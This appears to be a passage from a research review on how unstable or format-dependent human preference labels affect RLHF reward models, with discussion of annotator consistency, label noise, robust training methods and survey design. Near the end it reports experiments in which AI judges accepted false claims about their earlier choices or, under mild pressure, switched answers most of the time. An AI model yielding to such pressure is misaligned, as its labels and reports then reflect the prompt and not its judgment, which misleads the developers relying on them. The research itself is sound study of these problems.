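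|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | Repeat the item later | Drop the answer or give it less weight | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | The answer depends on what comes to mind at the time | Reword the item | Improve the question and interpret answers cautiously | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the item or misunderstood the task | Look for illogical answers to clear-cut items | Fix the question or screen annotators | 4 (9%) |
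| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the person's values or tastes | Check that it survives the other tests | Train on it | 1 (2%) |

Ghafouri and colleagues put the greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100 in the first category because they could think of no preference that the scores might express. Their example of the second is a non-committal reply to a question about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The same person scored it 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one time and evasive at another. In one case classed as an artifact, the model only repeated the user's question, and the person scored the reply 47 and 1. The only case classed as a genuine preference was a reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, which scored 63 and 85. They took these scores to reflect a real view that the person had not fully settled.

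The percentages describe only these 44 cases, all of which were selected for being inconsistent. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, the percentages therefore can't show what share of PRISM's answers are non-attitudes. A dataset in which 99% of scores reflected stable preferences could still contain 44 cases like these.

The classification also depended more on the researchers' judgment of the content than on the tests. All 44 cases repeated the same wording, yet Ghafouri and colleagues classified 14 as constructed preferences, for which the proposed test is rewording. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 on subjective, value-laden or creative material. The type of content was one of their criteria for assigning the categories, so a strong association was likely from the start, although they consider it evidence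 that the categories are meaningful.

A more basic difficulty is that people with genuine preferences also change their answers. In their formal account, Ghafouri and colleagues assume that someone with a genuine preference will nearly always answer equivalent questions the same way. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, even a steady preference can produce many changed answers. Someone who finds two answers equally good will repeat a forced choice only half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues associate that rate with non-attitudes, but finding two answers equally good is an opinion. Ratings can better separate such opinions from non-attitudes, because someone who is indifferent can consistently rate both answers 70.

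Li and colleagues have evidence that people's harm ratings in PluriHarms are partly stable. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 100 of a person's ratings and asked it to predict the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 25.4 when they gave it the group's average ratings instead. Some of the improvement may come from learning how high or low each person tends to rate. But if most of the ratings had been random, a person's earlier ratings would have done little to predict the rest.

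### When annotators read the question differently

Repeating and rewording items can't detect an annotator who consistently misreads the question. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a parent's diagnosis. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and prefers the answer with the most medical detail. Another takes it to mean emotionally supportive and prefers the kinder answer, and a third looks for practical steps. All three could give the same scores next month and pass every consistency test.

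Psychologists call this problem measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. If the three annotators want different things from a chatbot, a developer could personalise its answers. But the developer should rewrite the instructions if the annotators want the same things and only understood "helpful" differently, because personalising would build that misunderstanding into the system.

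Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria. They also recommend differential item functioning, a statistical method that checks whether people from different groups who agree on related items still answer a particular item differently. They did not apply either method to PRISM or PluriHarms, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement in those datasets comes from annotators reading the criteria differently.

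### Removing the less consistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent answers in PluriHarms do not average out. They report that, for 18.6% of prompts, keeping only the more consistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful.

For this analysis they measured consistency in another way. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme:

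inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

Each random set contained as many prompts as the theme. A ratio of 0.5 means a person's ratings vary half as much within the theme as they do in general. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the annotators at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five people for each prompt, and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average.

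The figure of 18.6% seems too high. According to the appendix, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the draw included only the more consistent half, and on another 11 when it included only the less consistent half. Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both experiments. Even 11% is probably more than a developer would find in an ordinary dataset, because Li and colleagues selected borderline prompts, on which a few votes can change the majority.

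The ratio also probably doesn't measure consistency in the relevant sense, because no question is repeated. The prompts in a theme can range from harmless to dangerous, and a careful annotator should rate them differently. One annotator might give every prompt about guns 80, while another gives a question about the law 5 and a request for black-market weapons 95. The first has the lower ratio and counts as more consistent, although the second has paid more attention to the content of each prompt.

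Someone who rates everything between 86 and 100 can never have a gap of 15 points, so high scores can also make people look consistent in this way. This affects the ratio less than the counts of 15-point gaps, because the ratio divides by each person's own spread. It might still affect the ratio if someone gives 100 to everything except a few harmless prompts that belong to no theme. That person's ratings would vary overall but not within any theme.

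A person's inconsistency ratio and average harm score had a correlation of −0.65, so excluding people with high ratios would mostly remove the more permissive annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the permissive scores as less stable judgments. But some of these people may believe that an AI system should answer more questions, and a developer who excluded them would be taking sides in a dispute about values. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, so they leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve one.

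### Carelessness, averaging and cost

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness, the obvious alternative explanation, is unlikely to account for the results on the reworded pairs. They point out that Li and colleagues had already excluded eight people who failed attention checks, and that the rest clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones on a set of unambiguous examples, with averages of 92 and 7. They think inattention should have affected those examples as much as the reworded pairs.

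However, only three of the more than 150 prompts were attention checks. Someone who failed to read one prompt in 20 would pass all three about 86% of the time, and a few such lapses would hardly change the averages for the unambiguous examples. The harmless questions about bank executives give a rough idea of how common lapses were. Five per cent of people scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, probably not deliberately. Lapses at that rate would explain about a fifth of the large gaps on the app and reactor prompts. The rest probably come from real uncertainty about borderline requests, from the wording, or from both.

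Another objection is that reward models already allow for noise, which averages out over many answers. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that some errors are systematic and would need to be modelled explicitly. Both sides are partly right. When Broukhim and colleagues had new people rate answers from PRISM, the average score was within half a point of the original average. Similar averages do not prove that the same answers scored well both times, but the new readers' ratings also became much more reliable when averaged. Averaging more people would remove most of the random changes on the app prompts, but not the 15-point difference between the reactor prompts, because there the scores tended to move in the same direction.

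Critics might also object that systems trained on human feedback work well in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this and suggest three explanations. The faulty labels may do no harm in typical use, models may learn the right patterns despite them, or the human evaluations that make the systems look good may have the same faults as the training labels. They have no evidence to choose among these, and they concede that they do not know how common invalid answers are or whether the problem is worse for value-laden questions than for factual ones. They respond to the complaint that their categories rest on assumptions by arguing that the usual practice makes a stronger assumption, that every answer is valid, which developers rarely test.

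Cost is a weaker objection, at least for simple repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of five annotators who each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items would add $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, in a different session where possible and otherwise with at least 20 other items in between.

For important datasets, they suggest adding reworded versions of 10 to 15% of the items. Their cheapest design gives each version to different annotators, which adds almost no labelling cost but can't show whose answers change.

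## What unstable labels do to a reward model

The value of such checks depends on how inconsistent labels affect training. A change of format can cause both random errors, which partly cancel out across many answers, and systematic errors, which do not.

### Random and systematic errors under the Bradley-Terry formula

Suppose answer A deserves a score 1.0 higher than answer B, where "deserves" refers to what people would prefer in the setting the developer cares about, such as speech for a voice assistant. By the formula, people in that setting pick A with probability p = 73%. Now suppose annotators misread some answers or press the wrong button, so that a random share f of the labels comes out reversed. Then:

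share of labels favouring A = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = 0.5 + (1 − 2f)(p − 0.5)

If each label has a 15% chance of being reversed (f = 15%), 66% of the labels favour A, and fitting gives a gap of about 0.67, which is too small but still puts A ahead. Random reversals pull the share towards 50% and move it past 50% only if they affect more than half of the labels. More data makes up for the lost precision. The number of labels needed to tell which answer leads grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2f)², which is about 2 when f is 15% and about 6 when it is 30%.

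When a format hides A's strengths, collecting more labels only makes the developer surer of the wrong answer. A transcript might do this if A's appeal lies in the tone of voice. If the format shifts the gap by −1.5, to −0.5, only 38% of people pick A. The majority of 11 labels would still favour A by luck about 20% of the time, but with 101 labels that chance falls to about 0.5%.

| Labels | Share favouring A | Fitted gap |
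|---|---|---|
| From the intended setting, without errors | 73% | 1.00 |
| The same, with 15% reversed at random | 66% | 0.67 |
| From a format that shifts the gap by −1.5 | 38% | −0.50 |
| Half from the intended setting, half from the shifted format | 55% | 0.22 |

The mixed gap of 0.22 does not match the gap in either format. It also depends on how many labels the developer bought in each, and B overtakes A once about 65% of the labels come from the shifted format. The total does not reveal the problem, since reversing 38% of the labels at random would also leave 55% in favour of A. A developer who has not recorded the format of each label cannot tell a mix of formats from random reversals.

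Even a small systematic shift in the labels can matter after the last stage of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressing work may change which answers annotators prefer. They have not measured this effect, but their arithmetic applies to anything that shifts some of the labels in one direction. If 20% of the labels come from conditions that make people 15 points more likely to pick a certain style, that style's overall share rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, and the fitted reward gap rises by 0.12.

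Policy training then multiplies the odds of producing the favoured answer rather than the other by e^(change in gap / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, a change of 0.12 more than triples those odds. Training magnifies genuine preferences in the same way, so a small shift does the most harm where people have little real preference between the answers.

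### What the labels cannot reveal

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes both kinds of error with one equation:

fitted gap = default + attention × true gap

The default is anything that favours one answer regardless of its merit, such as its position or format. Attention is how strongly annotators respond to the real difference. In the example above, the gap of −0.5 is a default of −1.5 plus a true gap of 1.0, but a default of zero and a true gap of −0.5 would give the same result, and in that case people really would prefer B. Xing proves that comparison labels alone cannot distinguish such explanations, no matter how many labels there are or how large the reward model is. An even split is ambiguous too, because the answers may be equally good or may differ in a way that annotators failed to notice.

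Uneven attention can also produce the wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, A deserves a score of 2, B deserves 1 and C deserves 0. Annotators respond strongly to the difference between B and C but weakly to the others, so they might pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. If they compare each pair equally often, the formula gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0. B comes first because it wins 64% of its comparisons, while A wins 60%. A developer could create such data by showing some pairs in a clear format and others in a confusing one.

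No single set of scores fits all the pairs in data of this kind, and this misfit can be detected. Xing tested for it in about 15,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, and pooling different prompts and voters could also have caused it.

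A good fit is not evidence that the format had no influence. If people favour concise answers whatever the question, the formula adds the bonus for brevity to each concise answer's score and still fits the data perfectly.

### Annotators who defend the answer they rejected

People can also lose track of which answer they preferred, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In experiments that began in 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

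In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the procedure with AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers side by side. After some choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), the justification did not mention that anything was wrong, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none of their four swaps.

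One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then displayed a rival answer that called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate". AI models sorted all 200 justifications by which answer they drew on, and Wu checked the results:

| What the justification drew on | Share of swaps |
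|---|---|
| The answer the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| The substituted answer | 21.0% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |
| The person reported the swap | 9.0% |

Wu takes the result as evidence that annotators construct their preferences while answering. But the swaps came after the choice, so they did not change the recorded label, and nobody was given the same choice twice. Someone might pick the same answer every time and still forget which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they chose. A third of the justifications described the original choice, which suggests that some people remembered their reasons for it.

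Some participants may also have noticed a swap without reporting it. Nine people who had reported no swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. An online worker who suspects a software fault may prefer to finish the task rather than report it, although the questionnaire could have prompted the suspicion. The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. But some participants gave reasons that drew on the substituted answer, so a developer cannot treat a plausible written reason as proof that a label is sound.

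Later work on choice blindness comes closer to showing that preferences themselves can change. People whose choices of faces had been swapped kept the false preference in later choices. In another experiment, reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. An annotation tool that showed an annotator's earlier choice incorrectly might therefore affect later labels, though Wu did not test this.

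### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In another experiment, Wu measured what wrong labels do to training. Wu took Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 161,000 training comparisons, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of them at random. Wu then trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and repeated the training with different random seeds.

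Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's reward margin, which is Wu's term for the average gap in reward score between the preferred and rejected answers in the test data. Halving the larger model's margin took 32.6%. Accuracy changed little at first. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

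A smaller margin is not necessarily damage, though Wu warns that a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the damage. If every gap halves, the ranking of answers stays the same, and the developer can compensate by weakening the penalty in policy training. By the formula, random swaps should at least halve every gap once they reach 25%, and should halve the largest gaps at lower rates.

Two other measures are more concerning. Swapping 10% of the labels changed which answer the smaller model scored higher in 11% of test pairs, though some of those changes would occur between any two training runs. The model also relied more on answer length, whose correlation with the score rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Random label errors can therefore strengthen a reward model's existing preference for a feature.

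Wu tested how this would affect the answers people receive by having a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then having each reward model pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The reward model trained on the original labels scored all the picks. When that model also did the picking, selection raised the score by 0.335. The gain was smaller for models trained with more swapped labels, and with 50% swapped, picking the best of 64 was no better than picking at random.

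The scores each reward model gave its chosen answers still rose as it had more answers to choose from. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization, but it would happen with any scoring rule, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer who judges progress by these scores will therefore see an improvement even if the answers are no better. The test also had no human judges, so if the original labels favoured long answers, picking long answers counted as success.

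Which labels were wrong mattered as much as how many. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and the smaller model disagreed with the one trained on the original labels on 40% of test pairs. Swapping the largest-margin pairs left most of the signal in place, with disagreement on 23% of test pairs, compared with 20% when the same share was swapped at random.

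This result would be bad for real datasets, because people are least consistent about close pairs. But the formula implies that reversing the clear pairs should do the most harm. When two answers are nearly equal, the label is nearly random, so reversing it should lose very little. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. Before developers rely on the result, researchers should repeat it with pairs that people, rather than a model, have judged to be close.

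Artificial swaps also differ from the errors a format causes. Random swapping reverses clear preferences as often as weak ones, though people seldom reverse clear ones. It also favours no particular kind of answer, whereas a format may well favour one. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) found signs of such one-sided errors in the same Anthropic data. The researchers estimated which labels contributed most to a reward model's bias towards length or flattery, and four people (two of them authors) judged the top 100 again. In the pairs related to length, the answer the original annotator preferred often contained factual errors, while the rejected one was more accurate.

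### What noise-robust training can repair

Theory and experiment agree that training can cope with many label errors when they are random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated comparisons in which noise had changed 33.6% of the labels. Performance followed much the same trend as without noise, although the researchers suspect that the trend needs more comparisons to emerge clearly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced real labels with arbitrary ones and measured the reward model's score on RewardBench. The score fell from 0.804 with 25% of labels replaced to 0.757 with 50% and 0.722 with 75%, and dropped to about chance only when all of them were replaced.

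A developer can also change the training penalty. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) covers penalties that are symmetric, meaning that the penalties for the two possible labels of a pair always add up to the same total, C. If a share f of labels is reversed at random, the expected penalty is:

(1 − f) × penalty + f × (C − penalty) = (1 − 2f) × penalty + fC

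The reward function with the lowest penalty on correct labels therefore also has the lowest penalty on noisy ones, as long as the error rate f is below 50%. The usual logarithmic penalty lacks this property. The proof also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the content of the answers.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, dropped that condition. They worked with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but uses the same Bradley-Terry formula. They assume that annotators form a true preference and that the label is then reversed with a probability that depends on features such as the answers' length. Their method estimates this probability for every pair while training the model. If the probability exceeds 50%, training pushes the model towards the answer that the label rejects.

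To test the method, they reversed labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated AI answers, according to such features. They then measured how often a small language model's implied scores picked the better answer in clean test pairs:

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Correction that assumes one error rate for all pairs | Xu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
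| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With 40% of labels reversed, the correction for a single error rate did worse than guessing, while the new method lost very little accuracy. The test suited the method, because the reversals came from the same type of model that the method uses to find them. The method also needs a reasonable first estimate of the true preferences. In another test, with 20% of labels reversed, accuracy was 98.6% with a warm-up stage at the start of training and 85.0% without one.

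When a developer collects labels in several formats, the most useful feature for a model would be the format. If the developer has recorded it, a model can estimate how preferences differ between, say, text and speech. But the developer can't tell from the labels which format gives the right answer, and has to decide whether to treat one as the truth and the other as a source of errors.

A simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) shows most clearly how little training can repair without such information. The method gives each comparison a weight from 0 to 1. A weight of 1 uses the label as given, one half ignores it, and 0 reverses it. Most weights stay at 1, and the method lowers one only when the model strongly favours the response that the label ranks lower.

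In the simulation, a preference was a weighted sum of an answer's features. A trained model could make all the weights too small or get their relative importance wrong. Luo and colleagues measured the second error as an angle from the true preference. When the reversals depended on a feature unrelated to the preference, the angle averaged about 34 degrees with ordinary DPO, 32 with the new method, and 9 with training on the correct labels. The new method reduced the total error by a fifth, from 0.67 to 0.53, but nearly all of the improvement was in the size of the weights rather than their relative importance.

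Reversed labels are hard to detect partly because a single label contains too little information. Luo and colleagues show that even someone who knew the true scores would often misjudge whether a label had been reversed. If reversed and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is 1 / (1 + e^gap), where gap is the difference between the two responses' true scores. That is 27% for a gap of 1.0 and 5% for a gap of 3.0, so nobody can reliably spot reversed labels in close pairs without asking again.

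The method did better at training a real language model, where the reversals were random. With 10% of its labels reversed, ordinary DPO won 46% of comparisons against a model trained on the original labels, and with 30% reversed it won 35%. The new method won 53% and 55%. It also won 53% with no labels reversed, so its advantage does not come only from finding reversed labels. It flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11 to 13% of the others.

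### Whether AI judges escape the problem

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and a developer can make its answers almost perfectly repeatable by turning off randomness in its output. Wu tested whether such judges also keep track of their choices better than people do. Fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, each chose between the answers in 200 pairs and explained their choices. The next message congratulated the model on choosing the answer it had actually rejected and asked it to elaborate.

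Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33% of the time. These rates look much better than the human result, but the models' first answers were still in the conversation, while people had to rely on memory. When the first answer contained only the choice, without reasons, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost never accepted the statement in either condition.

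Mild pressure had a much larger effect. When the message described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. All fifteen models are older than the best models of late 2026, which may switch less often. Labelling programs also don't normally dispute the judge's choices, so these figures do not mean that 91% of automatic labels are unstable, but they do show that a prompt that hints at the expected answer could decide the label.

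Repeatable labels can also be systematically wrong. People have different biases, some of which cancel out across a large group. If one AI judge labels a whole dataset, any preference it has for answers that are long, shown first or written by models similar to itself affects all the labels. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that adding a few human labels to a large set of AI labels does not generally remove such biases, because the AI labels outnumber the human ones.

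They propose using the human labels to measure the bias instead. On a small set of pairs that have both kinds of label, the program calculates how much the training penalty changes when the AI's labels replace the human ones. It then subtracts that difference from the penalty on the full AI-labelled set. The same method could in principle correct for the effect of a format. A developer could collect most labels from video, have people also judge a sample of the pairs beside a real robot, and use that sample to correct the rest.

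Xia and colleagues trained a language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They reversed 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. The trained model beat the starting model in 84% of comparisons after ordinary training on this mixture, 93% after the corrected training, and 96% after training on entirely correct labels. Random reversals are the easy case, and this test does not show how well the correction handles a judge with a consistent bias. *ABC-Align* (2026) describes a simulation better suited to testing that, in which the judge scores answers by a rule that differs from the true one in a fixed direction and by an amount the experimenter sets.

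## Designing the question and the interface to shape the answers

A developer who corrects faulty labels after collecting them has to make assumptions about how the faults arose. The alternative is to change the question or the screen so that people's answers fit the training formula from the start. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple driving game. They wanted people to keep the same goals but choose in the way the training formula describes.

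### Two ways to judge a path

In the game, a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the game. Each move on ordinary road loses 1 point, and a coin adds 1. Participants compare two short paths, usually of three moves each.

Suppose the destination is five moves away. One path goes three moves towards it, while the other goes three moves in the opposite direction and picks up a coin on the last move.

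| | Towards the destination | Away from it, with a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Points collected | −3 | −2 |
| Most points still available afterwards | 48 | 42 |
| Best possible final score | 45 | 40 |
| Shortfall from the best decisions | 0 | 5 |

The detour is better if people judge by the points collected, which researchers call partial return. The direct path is better if they judge by the shortfall, called regret:

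regret = best possible final score at the start − (points collected + most points still available)

The Bradley-Terry formula can use either partial return or regret. It predicts that 27% of people will choose the direct path if it uses partial return, and more than 99% if it uses regret. Most programs that learn from comparisons of behaviour assume partial return. If nearly everyone picks the direct path because it is the better decision, such a program will wrongly infer that the moves earn points or that coins are bad. The same researchers had found earlier that regret describes people's choices better.

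The distinction matters for robots and for language models that act over many steps. It mostly disappears when an annotator judges a single complete answer, because no further decisions follow.

### Showing, training and rewording

Every participant first learned what each object in the game was worth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tried three changes, each aimed at one of the two rules, and compared the results with a control group.

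- Showing the quantity: the screen displayed each path's points or its regret, without any instruction to use the number.
- Training: participants learned to calculate the quantity, practised choosing by it with feedback, and then judged 50 pairs.
- Rewording: the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

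In another experiment, participants trained on the delivery game and then judged paths in a space game with different objects and points. The table shows the share of choices that matched each rule.

| Change and target rule | People (changed, control) | Match in control group | Match after the change | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown, partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
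| Number shown, regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training, partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Training, regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, then a new game, partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, then a new game, regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| New question, partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| New question, regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |

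Showing the number had large effects, but a developer could not do this in practice, because calculating it requires knowing the goals that training is meant to discover. Rewording takes almost no effort and had a smaller effect. The significance tests treat each answer as independent, but one unusual person in a group of ten supplies a tenth of the answers, so the results with small groups are less certain than they look.

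Training in regret did not carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired participants. Those trained in regret found it harder to focus than those trained in partial return, but their average difficulty rating was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7. A simpler explanation may be that the control group's choices already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

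A reworded question can also have an unintended effect. In another version of the game, a vehicle that entered a tunnel came out of a randomly chosen one, so a good decision could end badly. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. The question did not significantly increase the weight people gave to outcomes, but it significantly moved their answers towards regret. The researchers had picked their wordings by voting on their own suggestions. Trying several wordings on a few annotators first would be safer.

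### What the reward functions learned

Labels that fit the formula better are useful only if training on them produces better behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned reward functions from samples of the answers and worked out how a vehicle would drive to maximise each one. They counted the driving as near-optimal if its true score was more than 90% of the way from the score of random driving to the best possible score.

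Showing the quantity generally led to near-optimal driving more often, and so did both new questions in the original game. Training in regret helped too. The researchers judged these results from graphs, without significance tests. Some of the gains may be due to chance, particularly in the space game, where training in regret improved the reward functions without bringing the answers any closer to regret.

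Training people in partial return made their answers fit the rule much better, yet the reward functions learned from those answers did poorly, probably because of the choice of pairs. If both paths have three moves, adding 2 points to every move raises both totals by 6 and leaves the gap unchanged. Comparing the two paths therefore can't show whether a move loses 1 point or earns 1. The difference matters because a vehicle that earns a point for every move should keep driving and never deliver anything. Pairs in which one path ends early can show which is correct, but only 72 of the 500 pairs were of this kind. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial answers to pairs in which one path reached the destination early.

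The same ambiguity may explain why the Bonn robot trained on first-person video took such long routes. In both cases, a developer could improve the interface and still get bad behaviour, because the comparisons leave out something the robot needs to learn.

### Whether this manufactures agreement

A critic could say these methods only teach people to give the answers the developer wants. The researchers asked trained participants which path had the highest "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", not which path they preferred. Participants later rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but 4.2 for partial return, so many people trained in partial return gave answers they did not fully endorse.

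Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that a person's underlying goals stay fixed and the interface changes only how the person expresses them. On this view, training is like asking people to give a temperature in Celsius because the program expects Celsius. They also considered whether the changes had simply taught people more about the game, which should have made the answers fit both rules better. Instead, the answers mainly moved towards the target rule.

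This defence works well in the game because the researchers had taught everyone the goals. They could compare each learned reward function with the true points and exclude people who had not understood the game or had chosen a path that hit a sheep. They removed 33 of 60 people from the rewording experiment and 19 of 49 from the first training experiment. That experiment lost 9 of 19 people from its control group but only 1 of 11 from its regret group, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

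Real annotators aren't given a table of points for considerate driving or good advice. If they form a preference while answering, as Slovic argues, practising a rule may change what they want, and the developer has no true goal to check their answers against. Annotators may also have aims of their own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm.

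### Feedback as a survey

Survey researchers have long dealt with answers that depend on how the question is asked. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that collecting human feedback is partly survey research, because developers draw out, filter and combine people's judgments. They find current practice weak, by the standards of survey research, at establishing that a question measures what it is meant to measure and at defining whose opinions the annotators represent. Booth is also an author of the driving-game paper.

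D'Alonzo and colleagues describe RLHF as a form of content moderation, since the labels determine which outputs a system may produce. Developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. A label can therefore reflect the developer's policy as much as the rater's preference. After reading OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards, the researchers concluded that developers disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate these choices.

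The design of a labelling task can affect the trained model even when annotators are classifying text and not stating a preference. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) collected labels for hate speech and offensive language with five versions of the same task, then trained a language model on each set. The amount of text labelled as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and the models differed in performance and predictions. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) extends the idea to AI annotators by varying the task structure, the batch size, whether the prompt asks for a confidence rating, and which model does the labelling. It calls the resulting variation in labels "instrument uncertainty".

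Good survey practice also depends on what the answers are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence, and exercising authority on behalf of the public. Evidence can be about a fact or about the public's views, and each kind needs its own method.

| What annotators do | Who should do it | Example of a question | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
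|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' labels or with other annotators | Majority |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare with other annotators | Usually the majority |
| Give evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Do not expect annotators to agree | Keep the share who gave each answer |
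| Exercise authority for the public | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Do not expect annotators to agree | Depends on what is fair, perhaps majority rule |

Developers often mix these roles. The OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT in 2022 wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Yet in their instructions they asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. Coyne expects such instructions to produce a mix of guesses about company policy, independent judgments and personal views, which may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

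Training annotators to apply a rule, as in the driving game, makes sense if they stand in for the designers but not if they represent the public, because the developer would then be telling them what to answer. Repeating items works whichever role annotators have, since it only compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones.

### What the practical remedies can do

Using one fixed interface is the easiest precaution, and de Heuvel and colleagues recommended it for robot routes. It prevents a developer from mistaking a difference between interfaces for a difference between behaviours. However, it does not remove a bias that the interface gives to every label, such as when all the raters watch from above and cannot see the robot nod.

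Recording the format takes little more than an extra column in the dataset. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) treat each piece of feedback as depending on the person's state (such as knowledge or tiredness), the interface and the system under training. These three factors are a useful guide to what to record. Eckman (2025) advises developers to document everything, test the instructions and the labelling tool beforehand, and write at an eighth-grade reading level.

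A record is most useful when people judge some of the same pairs in more than one format. If a developer collected all the easy comparisons as text and all the hard ones as speech, they could not tell from the records whether format or difficulty caused a difference in the labels.

The case for collecting labels in the format users will encounter is stronger, but the evidence is incomplete and the process can be slow and expensive. Listeners objected to long answers more than readers did, and a pedestrian notices gestures that an overhead camera does not capture. No experiment has trained one system on labels from the realistic format and another on the same number of cheaper labels, then tested both with users. Listening to two answers takes longer than skimming them, and in-person comparisons of robot behaviour require a room, a robot and someone to supervise.

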